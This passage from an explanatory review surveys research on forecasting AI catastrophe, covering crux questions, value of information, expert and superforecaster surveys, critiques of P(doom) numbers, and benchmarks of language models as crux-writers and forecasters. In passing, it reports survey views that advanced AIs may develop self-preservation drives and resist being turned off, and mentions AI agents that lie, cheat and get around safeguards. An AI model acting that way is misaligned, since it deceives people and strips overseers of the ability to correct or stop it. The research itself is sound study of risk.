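| Experts think an extinction-level pathogen is possible and could be cheap to make | 2030 | Interview | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | Interview | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | Interview | 0.37% | 14.71% |
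| OpenAI says it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | 2027 | Platform | 0.28% | – |
| An AI passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor | 2030 | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| An AI matches graduate students in a two-hour exam | 2040 | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| An AI makes a high-quality feature film from a prompt | 2028 | Platform | 0.00% | – |

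According to the superforecasters, nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions about 2030 or earlier, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among questions about later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

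This comparison is rather easy to win, because someone who asks whether a language model will beat a chess grandmaster probably just wants to know the answer and has no reason to care what it implies about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues say the result should not be surprising, but they think it is still useful to people who use forecasts for policy and planning. They argue that more informative questions are likely to be better cruxes for future decisions, so it may be worth investing in finding them. They also suggest that platforms might produce equally good questions if they rewarded people for writing informative ones.

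A more demanding test would compare the interviews with a quicker method that had the same goal, such as giving superforecasters an hour to write the most informative questions they could. Without such a test, it's impossible to tell how much of the advantage came from interviewing experts and how much from simply looking for informative questions.

The interview questions covered a different mix of subjects from the platform questions. About 20% of the topic labels that the researchers gave to the interview questions were for alignment and another 20% for harms caused by AI, compared with 12% and 7% for platform questions. One of the researchers also compared 31 alignment ideas from the interviews with existing platform questions and judged that only two were already wholly or mostly covered. This rating is subjective, and the researcher had conducted many of the interviews, but it suggests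 that the experts were not just repeating what forecasters had already asked.

The main comparison used only the superforecasters' ratings, and the experts' ratings look less favourable to the method. The experts rated only two platform questions, and the one about the two-hour exam scored higher than nine of the 11 interview questions they rated. This is weak evidence because only four experts answered that question. Still, nobody has shown that people worried about AI find the interview questions more informative than the platforms' best ones.

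### How much one answer can matter

The 3.55% for administrative disempowerment comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of that 0.1% was therefore in scenarios where the event happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and the question's POM for them was 25%. The other seven gave the event an 18% chance on average, but on average would not have changed their forecasts of extinction if it happened.

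Without that one answer, the question's mean would be about 0.5%. The mean for all the interview questions about 2030 would fall by about a third but would still be well above the mean for the platform questions. The evidence that interview questions do better overall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the ranking of individual questions. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant differences between any two individual questions.

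The top question also owed its place to one strong opinion. It did not pass the first round, in which the researchers ranked questions by the superforecasters' median value of information, but they brought it back for a later survey. Its mean POM was the highest among the later-dated questions both times, so it probably rose because the researchers switched from medians to means.

McCaslin and colleagues defend the mean on the grounds that one unusual person in a group of eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is reasonable if the person's opinion is stable. But two months earlier, in the one-minute round, the same superforecaster's answers had given administrative disempowerment a POM of only 1.8%. At that point the pathogen question was their favourite, with a POM of 43%, which later fell to 1.2%. (The wording of the pathogen question had changed in the meantime,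 but the other had not.)

Across all the superforecasters, the values of the 2030 questions had almost no correlation between the two rounds (0.03). The question about deep learning revenue had a value of zero in everyone's answers in the first round, but ranked second among the 2030 questions in the second. The correlation for questions about later dates was 0.99, but this seems to be mostly due to the top question, since the correlations for the lower-scoring questions were between 0.1 and 0.4.

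### What each group wanted to know

The superforecasters' two highest-scoring questions are about AI doing visible harm. The experts also found some questions about harm informative, but they found the question of whether anyone had built an aligned AGI much more informative. In their interviews, 15 of the 21 experts had named something about alignment as a warning sign. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that sceptics expect to learn little from news about alignment because they see it as a technical problem like others that people have solved.

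The two groups also drew opposite conclusions from the question about aligned AGI. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would multiply their forecast of extinction by 1.5 on average, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. The superforecasters may have taken the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI at all, which the question's wording allows.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments may be focusing too much on AI capabilities and investment, and too little on alignment and actual harm. The ratings only partly support this. Superforecasters ranked deep learning revenue, a measure of commercial growth, third, and experts ranked human-level performance in an exam, a measure of capability, third.

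In *Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization*, Hickman (2025), a co-author of the study, offers another reason for such differences. People build their views from different basic concepts, so a question that is central to one person's thinking may play no part in another's. The ratings fit this explanation, since every question had at least one respondent who learned little or nothing from it. Hickman would rather have two people forecast on each other's trees and discuss where they differ than give everyone the same tree.

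### Informative questions and early ones

The top-scoring question would be a poor early warning, because the answer would be "yes" only after AI had killed a million people and governments had failed to respond. Value of information measures only how much an answer would change a forecast, not how much time would be left to act on it. Hickman would ban any crux whose criteria overlap with those of the ultimate question, but this rule still allows cruxes about events very close to the one in the ultimate question.

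The problem is partly mathematical. If an early event raises the risk of extinction only by making a later event more likely, the early event can't be more informative about extinction than the later one. Information theorists call this result the data-processing inequality.

For example, suppose someone puts extinction at 10% and gives the later event a 20% chance. Their forecast would rise to 40% if it happened and fall to 2.5% if it did not. The early event has a 25% chance, and the later event has a 50% chance if it happens and a 10% chance if it does not. The forecasts then work out as follows:

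| | Extinction if yes | Extinction if no | POM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early event | 21.25% | 6.25% | 6% |
| Later event | 40% | 2.5% | 30% |

The early event scores a fifth as much, though it may be far more useful to a government that needs years to prepare. Ranking questions by POM alone therefore tends to favour late ones. Comparing questions with similar deadlines is fairer, and the researchers did this when they compared questions from the interviews with those from the platforms.

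The experts' average POM was much lower for questions about 2030 (0.63%) than for those about 2040 to 2070 (5.9%, p = .043). The superforecasters' averages for the interview questions were much closer, at 1.2% and 1.5%. If the experts are right about what would change their minds, what happens in the next few years probably won't change them much.

The pathogen question is a promising exception, at least for sceptics. It concerns the conditions for a disaster, so the answer could be "yes" before anyone is harmed. The superforecasters gave "yes" a 39% chance, and it was the 2030 question they most agreed was informative. But the experts learned little from it, and on average it would have slightly lowered their forecast.

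The interviewers always began with the earliest date. They wonder whether working backwards from the latest date would produce different questions, but have not tried it. It might help, because an interviewee who had just described a late danger could then look for its first signs.

### Whether a warning would make people safer

The experts would raise their forecast of extinction from about 17% to 32% if the administrative disempowerment question resolved "yes". Will Aldred, commenting on McCaslin and colleagues' summary of the study, found this surprising. He thought such an event might show that AI was dangerous but might also frighten governments and companies into acting, and it wasn't obvious to him which effect would be larger.

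Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that only a few experts had rated each question, and that those experts might not expect this kind of harm to provoke much response. She added that the concerned participants in the 2023 debate had leaned the other way on the much deadlier "escalating warning shots", though only in the longer version of that question.

The question's wording may partly explain the experts' answer. The interviewee had specified an inadequate response, which removes most of Aldred's reason for optimism, but the question writers left that condition out. Each expert had to guess how the world would respond, and readers can't tell from the published average what they assumed. The question about a million deaths kept the condition, but the experts never rated it.

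### The cost of the method

The process required 24 hours of interviews, the writing of 75 questions, and about nine hours of rating by each superforecaster, if they kept to the suggested times. McCaslin and colleagues consider this too much work for most purposes. They recommend shorter interviews that each produce one or two finished questions, and perhaps using language models. *CruxBench* (2026) now measures how well language models write informative cruxes.

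Interviewers often ran out of time, and some interviewees, mostly older professors, wouldn't stick to the format. Many interviewees proposed dramatic but improbable events instead of more likely but duller ones. The interviewers also regret not asking how likely each event was, which would have let them estimate its value during the interview. But several experts said the exercise had made them think in new ways, and most were happy to give an hour, though they were much less willing to rate questions afterwards.

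Good questions are of limited use if nobody forecasts on them, and McCaslin and colleagues suspected that theirs were too complicated to be fun. They posted the best ones on Metaculus and Manifold in August 2024. By January 2025, 16 forecasters on Metaculus had answered *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* and gave it a 7.9% chance. Manifold's question with the same title had five traders in December 2025 and stood at 34%. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, on how likely extinction would be after each of the main indicators, had two traders in May 2026. The most popular Manifold question in the comparison, about AI making a feature film, had 1,023 traders.

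## What surveys and expert panels show about the disagreement

The 2023 debate and the interviews involved a few dozen people, many of whom the researchers had picked for their views or found through their own contacts. A survey can reach thousands of people and depends less on whom the researchers know. But respondents usually give only an overall forecast or say whether they agree with a statement. To calculate how much an event matters as a crux, researchers also need the same person to forecast the probability of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.

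### How far researchers differ

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest survey of AI researchers, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Of them, 1,321 answered a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

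Half the respondents gave 5% or less and so contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean, which means the other half must average at least 27.4%. That is close to the concerned participants' starting mean of 28.4% in the 2023 debate, though the survey question covered more outcomes and set no deadline.

The choice of respondents makes a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question from an audience at Harvard, surveyed before the event began. The audience had chosen to come, which probably explains much of the gap, but the question was also worded slightly differently and was asked after over two more years of AI progress.

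Estimates also depend on the definition of catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. But a loss of $100 billion, less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina, could count as catastrophic.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such forecasts. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. They rated their familiarity with four AI safety concepts and four machine learning concepts, then their agreement with nine statements. Field had drawn the statements from 42 interviews in which AI experts responded to arguments about existential risk.

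The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that future systems would have a drive for self-preservation and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

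The last three columns show average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
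| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differ little from other respondents on whether advanced AI systems will try to preserve themselves. They differ much more on whether people could turn such systems off and whether AGI is close enough to worry about. This suggests that control is more likely to be a crux than self-preservation. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

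Field measured concern by how much respondents agreed with these statements, but agreement can't be converted into a change in someone's forecast. A person might firmly believe that AI systems will be easy to turn off and still not become much more worried on learning that they won't be.

### Familiarity and concern

Many of the experts knew little about AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight, which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

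Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

His data only weakly support this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety.

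The safety researchers alone could account for most of the correlation. The group averages imply a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and calling the risks overstated. If being a safety researcher also had a correlation of 0.5 with knowing the concept, which seems plausible, the overall correlation would be −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2, even if knowing the concept made no difference to people's views within either group.

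Field also tested for a causal effect by randomly assigning each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading can't give people much knowledge of the subject, and only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text. The 2023 debate is stronger evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments, because the sceptics there could list most of the other side's main arguments and their forecasts still hardly moved.

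### The expert panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer to measuring cruxes, because its members answer some questions under stated assumptions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Across all the questions, about half the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so knowing which expert to trust would still leave much of the uncertainty.

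In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe caused directly by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The middle row below shows the overall forecasts from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The other rows show forecasts assuming that by 2030 AI is still only a capable assistant (slow progress), or that it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks (rapid progress).

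| Median expert's chance of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament forecast a 5% chance of nearly the same event by 2050 and 12% by 2100, more than twice the panel's overall forecasts. The two studies more likely recruited different kinds of experts than captured a drop in concern, since it would be odd if four years of fast AI progress had reassured everyone.

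Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for the two later dates and by more than twelve for 2030. To see how good a crux it is, we also need its probability. In an earlier round, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts gave rapid progress by 2030 an average of 23%. Someone with that probability and the median forecasts for 2100 would lower their forecast from 5% to 3.5% if progress were not rapid:

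(5% − 0.23 × 10%) / 0.77 = 3.5%

This person would get 3.4% as much information from the question as from an oracle. That is more than the median of 2.43% for the concerned group's best question about 2030 in the 2023 debate.

This comparison is rough, because the imaginary forecaster combines averages and medians from different people and rounds. One reader of *Introducing LEAP* also doubts that the 23% is a probability. The question asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario in December 2030. Someone who expected 23% of them to choose "rapid" might be nearly certain that progress would not be rapid.

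The panel's optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Carlsmith and Soares had disagreed about this too, and the panel's answers suggest that the question also matters to other people.

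The institute also asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, a much smaller harm than extinction. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters are often less worried than experts about extinction, but evidently this isn't because they expect AI to be harmless.

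### Three cruxes about the arrival of AGI

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review the wider debate for RAND, a policy research organisation. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it.) They trace disagreement to three cruxes:

- capability, or how far current approaches can go;
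- diffusion, or how quickly AI will transform society;
- takeoff, or how quickly AI's abilities will grow.

Vague definitions may explain some of the disagreement. For example, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but their median for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Yet people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timing and risk.

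The review is mainly about when AGI will arrive, so its cruxes need not be cruxes for extinction. The closest questions with conditional forecasts give mixed results:

| Crux in the review | Closest question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Experts' forecast of catastrophe by 2100 is 10%, against 2% with slow progress |
| Diffusion | US growth of at least 4% a year to 2030 | Median value of information is zero for sceptics and concerned alike |
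| Diffusion | World growth above 15% in any year before 2070 | Most informative question for the concerned, who disagree about whether it is good news |
| Takeoff | A hundredfold fall within a month in the computing power AI needs | Second-best convergent crux, but removes only 1.4% of the median pair's disagreement |

Capability seems to matter to the panel's experts, but it can't explain much of the gap between the two sides of the 2023 debate, since both already expected AI to surpass humans by 2100. The participants' individual cruxes included whether researchers would solve alignment, whether AI systems would seek power and whether anything could kill everyone. None of these is among the review's three cruxes, because a person can forecast the date of AGI without an opinion on any of them.

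Two people could argue for years about whether language models will lead to AGI while agreeing that the danger of AGI doesn't depend on how it is built. The answer might change when they expect the danger, but it would be a poor crux for whether humanity survives.

### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these probabilities. They made the case in 2024 and reissued it in 2026 with a new preface, as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government may not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If it bans the open release of AI models, for instance, it owes everyone who would have benefited from them an explanation, which a forecaster's number does not provide. They do not object to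 forecasting in general, or to companies or researchers using forecasts of extinction. Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

A forecaster could try to justify the number with similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no set of past cases is perfect, and that an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it includes. But the cases people propose for AI, such as the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution, are almost no help in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

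Forecasters can instead calculate some risks from a reliable theory, as they partly can for asteroids, whose movements follow known physical laws. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people and advanced AI will behave, so forecasters of AI risk have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that putting a guess into numbers makes it look more rigorous than it is.

Ajeya Cotra's *Science and speculation* (2026) replied to the original essay before its reissue. She strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, but has more sympathy for their argument than most people who share her fears do. She compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence so that people with different suspicions can accept its verdicts. She thinks that if governments acted more readily on speculation, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully.

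But she also thinks these cautious standards are so slow that they could get people killed. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, roughly 80 years before scientists reached a consensus. AI changes too quickly even for ordinary experiments. In 2025, the evaluator METR found that AI tools slowed some programmers down, but when it tried to study newer tools, the experiment broke down because participants did not want to work without AI.

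Cotra hopes scientists will agree about the risks soon enough to justify serious technical standards. They can already study AI agents that lie, cheat and get around safeguards, and can see whose predictions come true. Her essay doesn't estimate the probability of such agreement or of extinction before 2040, and its argument doesn't need either number. She is relying on better evidence to persuade governments, which is largely compatible with what Narayanan and Kapoor want.

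### Whether observable events answer the objection

Crux questions tie an untestable forecast to events that people can observe, so they might help resolve the disagreement. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Tim Harford (2026) doubts that exchanging P(doom) estimates leads to serious discussion, but he sees promise in forecasting smaller losses from AI, which might reveal something about larger ones.

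A forecast of catastrophe built on a crux needs the probability of the crux, P(C), and the probability of catastrophe with and without it, P(U|C) and P(U|not C). Observing whether the crux occurs tests only P(C). Suppose two experts both give rapid progress a 23% chance, but if it happens, one would put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and the other at 0.1%. They will receive the same score in 2030 whether or not progress is rapid. If it is, their new forecasts will be 10% and 0.1%, and Narayanan and Kapoor could object to those as they did to the old ones.

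How much of the objection remains after conditioning depends on where the forecasters disagree. Alice and Bob, the imaginary pair with the ideal crux, disagreed almost entirely about economic growth by 2030, which forecasters can estimate from past data and check. Nearly all of the gap between Blake and Yael, a real pair, came from their conditional forecasts. For people like them, the objection mostly still applies, but to the conditional forecasts instead of the overall one.

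Smaller losses have a similar limitation. An event that kills a tenth of humanity kills about 16 million times as many people as one that kills 50, so any estimate of the larger risk based on the smaller event would depend heavily on an assumption about how harm scales. Forecasters also disagree about whether a deadly accident should make them more or less worried.

Governments can plan around observable events even if they don't trust the conditional forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which developments should prompt a review of plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They point out that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. A government taking this approach would have to explain why each development it chose mattered, but would not have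 to persuade anyone that the risk of extinction was 10%.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts of how the future would differ between policies, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a given action would change that chance. Most crux studies don't provide such forecasts. Participants in the 2023 debate mostly estimated what they could infer about the world from news of a law, but an official deciding whether to support the law needs an estimate of its effect alone.

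## AI systems as finders of cruxes and conditional forecasters

Officials who want to compare the likely effects of different policies need many conditional forecasts, and people produce them slowly. McCaslin and colleagues allowed about 20 minutes per question in their longer survey. A language model can answer thousands of such questions, and researchers can check its answers to those that resolve soon.

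A model can also answer the same question many times, which makes it practical to average its forecasts, as it hardly is with a person's. In a set of forecasts by the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), one member admits that their estimate swings between 0.2% and 20%, and wonders about polling themselves repeatedly and taking the geometric average (which would be 2%).

### Scoring a crux by the market's reaction

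*CruxBench* tests whether models can write informative cruxes. Its ultimate questions are 293 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and each comes with a randomly chosen 30-day window. The model gets up to ten news articles from before the window but no web search, and must propose one question that will have an answer within the window. A second model then looks up the answer and when it became known. Human checkers agreed with the second model 92.6% of the time.

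A crux's score depends on how far the market price of the ultimate question moved when the crux was answered. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the average price in the 24 hours after the answer from the average price in the 24 hours before. A crux without a clear answer scores zero.

The observed divergence is one branch of the VOI formula. The researchers can't see how the market would have moved if the crux had gone the other way, so they can't calculate the VOI of a single crux. But each branch occurs as often as its probability implies, so the average divergence over many cruxes estimates their average VOI. This works only if prices don't drift predictably when the news arrives. At every price level in the 2,088 cases, the average price after the news was within one percentage point of the price before it.

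| Model | Average VOI (bits) | Cruxes with a clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 92.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 93.9% |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 | – |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | – |

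VOI can also be measured in bits by using base-2 logarithms instead of base-10. Alice's question about self-copying AI has a VOI of 0.0045 on the base-10 scale, or 0.015 bits, which is about the same as an average crux from the best model.

Prices also move for reasons unrelated to the crux, and because the divergence is never negative, this noise raises every score. The random moment's score shows by how much, and only the top three models beat it by a statistically significant margin, even before correcting for the eight comparisons. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested, wrote clear questions about as reliably as the newest ones, so writing a question that someone can settle is evidently much easier than writing one that matters. Scores rise with general ability (a correlation of 0.90 across the eight models), which suggests that newer models will do better.

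Small differences in wording had large effects on how much a crux question moved the market. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one ultimate question was whether any of them would be returned by 31 December. Claude Opus 4.6's crux question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek V3.1's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits, while the charges, which came four days later when traders already expected them, moved it by 0.002 bits.

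The Louvre case also shows how the benchmark differs from the human studies. Rosenberg and colleagues asked people how far an answer would move them from their forecast that day. *CruxBench* counts only the movement in the last hours, so a crux whose answer gradually becomes obvious gets little credit, even if it was very informative when the model proposed it.

The method cannot directly score cruxes for extinction, because it needs an actively traded market on the ultimate question, and a bet on human extinction can never pay the winner. At most, the benchmark can identify models that write good cruxes on other subjects. Relying on those models for extinction cruxes would mean assuming that the skill carries over.

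### Asking a model for its own cruxes

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model can say in advance what its own forecasts will depend on. When a model forecasts the same event many times, its written reasoning varies. The paper defines a crux as a factual question on which these forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

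The forecasts covered 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts each, and 15 events from Metaculus, with about 30 each. One list of cruxes came from comparing the finished forecasts in pairs. The second came from a model that predicted the cruxes from several differently worded prompts, without seeing any forecasts. The third came from reading a single forecast.

The researchers then pooled two lists at a time, grouped cruxes that meant the same thing, and counted the groups containing cruxes from both lists. For comparison, they randomly reassigned the pooled cruxes to two lists.

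| Compared with cruxes from many forecasts | Groups in common | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball, predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball, from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus, predicted in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus, from one forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

Reber and colleagues describe the predictions as worse than a random shuffle. The shuffled figure is the overlap to expect if the predicted cruxes and the actual points of disagreement were samples from one pool, so it is not a baseline for guessing. The measured overlap was far lower, which means the model predicted systematically different cruxes from the ones its forecasts disagreed about. In one game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, while its forecasts disagreed about things like how many turnovers a team had forced ten days earlier.

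Vagueness was only part of the problem. A prompt asking for more specific cruxes cut the gap from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the shuffled figure fell, while the overlap stayed at about 17%. The models also had little special insight into themselves, since they predicted their own cruxes at most marginally better than another model's.

The forecasts came from small models. On the Metaculus events, the forecasting model could search the web, but the predicting model saw only the question. Every crux also counts equally, so the results can't show whether the model missed the important ones.

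A deeper problem with applying this to extinction is that a question can have a high VOI even when forecasts don't disagree about it. Suppose that in every forecast, a model gives researchers an even chance of solving alignment and predicts that survival depends on whether they do. That question would have a very high VOI, but it would not be a crux by Reber and colleagues' definition because the forecasts all agree about it. Their method is better at explaining why two forecasts differ than at finding events to watch for.

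Still, the result is a reason for caution about any study that asks forecasters to name their cruxes in advance, as the interviews and much of the 2023 debate did. People may be better at naming cruxes than small language models, but the superforecasters' ratings of the 2030 questions barely correlated from one round to the next.

### A weekly forecast of catastrophe

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts of AI catastrophe made entirely by AI systems. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the dashboard, which the institute updates weekly. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

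At launch, the institute used four models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. It chose them by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. The institute publishes the median of their forecasts. The table compares the models' first published forecasts with those of two groups of people, for a catastrophe in which AI kills at least about a tenth of the world's population.

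| Median chance of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

For a catastrophe of this size from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute reports 8.5% by 2050 from the models and 4.2% from the panel. Subtracting the AI figures leaves about 2.5 points for the models and 2.2 for the panel. So the models and the experts seem to agree fairly well about nuclear war, pandemics and the rest, and to disagree mostly about AI. (Subtracting medians is only approximate.)

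The four models' forecasts for 2050 also differ from one another, ranging from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Since the median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, and neither can be above 7.5%, the other three models must all be at 4.5% or more. Claude Opus 5's forecast is therefore at most a third of any other model's. Comparing its rationales with theirs, as Reber and colleagues did with basketball forecasts, would be an easy way to look for the reason.

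AIRO also makes conditional forecasts. The models first predict the highest score on the capabilities index six months ahead; their median prediction at launch was 176. They then forecast the risks again, assuming progress is faster or slower than predicted. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, its forecast of AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

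If 0.67% is typical of all the faster outcomes, the forecast for the slower half must be about 0.27% for the two halves to average 0.47%. The question "Will the score beat the median?" then gives about 1.4% of the information an oracle could. That is somewhat less than Alice's 2.08%, but the question resolves in six months instead of several years. The launch paper also includes some preliminary forecasts that assume particular policies, which are closer to what an official needs.

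### From smaller harms to larger ones

The dashboard also covers much smaller disasters, including cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and incidents with misaligned AI. It grades them by total harm, measured in deaths, illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford thinks smaller losses like these might reveal something about larger ones.

One way to test an AI forecaster is to check its forecasts of modest disasters. If a model gives each of a hundred such disasters a 5% chance, about five should happen. If 20 happen, its forecasts of larger disasters deserve less trust too.

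A crux can also change a forecast by providing evidence about the world. A disaster that kills 800 million people must also kill 100,000, so the probability of the larger loss given the smaller one, P(U|C), is P(U) divided by P(C). A forecaster who gives the larger loss 6% and the smaller one 30% should move to 20% on hearing only that deaths have passed 100,000. However, some of that 20% covers cases where deaths pass both thresholds almost at once, which leaves no time to act on the warning.

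Without a forecaster's judgement to connect the chance of losing 100,000 people to the chance of losing a tenth of humanity, someone has to assume how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. A common assumption is that the chance of a loss of at least x falls in proportion to x^−α for some constant α. The larger loss here is about 8,000 times the smaller, so if the smaller has a 20% chance, the larger has a chance of 0.2% when α is 0.5 and 0.0025% when α is 1. Years of data on small incidents might narrow down α in that range, but they can't show that the same curve continues up to an AI takeover.

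A smaller disaster may also have a different cause than extinction would. One forecast in Samotsvety's collection gives a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, with a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't. The overall chance of a million deaths is therefore 40% (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%). Three-tenths of that total comes from futures without superintelligence, in which people use weaker AI in wars or for other harmful purposes. Economic damage is an even looser guide to extinction risk, because a cyberattack that costs $220 billion and kills nobody passes the same threshold as 100,000 deaths.

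### How to score a conditional forecast

A forecaster who gives P(U|C) and P(U|not C) makes two predictions, but only one can be scored. If C happens, researchers score P(U|C) against whether U happens and discard the other forecast. If C doesn't happen, they score P(U|not C) instead. Forecasters still have a reason to be honest about both, because they don't know in advance which one will count, and they get the best expected score in either case by giving their true conditional probability.

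A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs, so researchers need about 2,000 questions to get 100 scored forecasts about what follows events with a 5% chance. At 20 minutes each, one person would need nearly 670 hours to answer them. Answering that many is quite feasible for a model. This may be the strongest reason to use models, since many red flags are very unlikely and people will probably never answer enough questions about them to build a track record.

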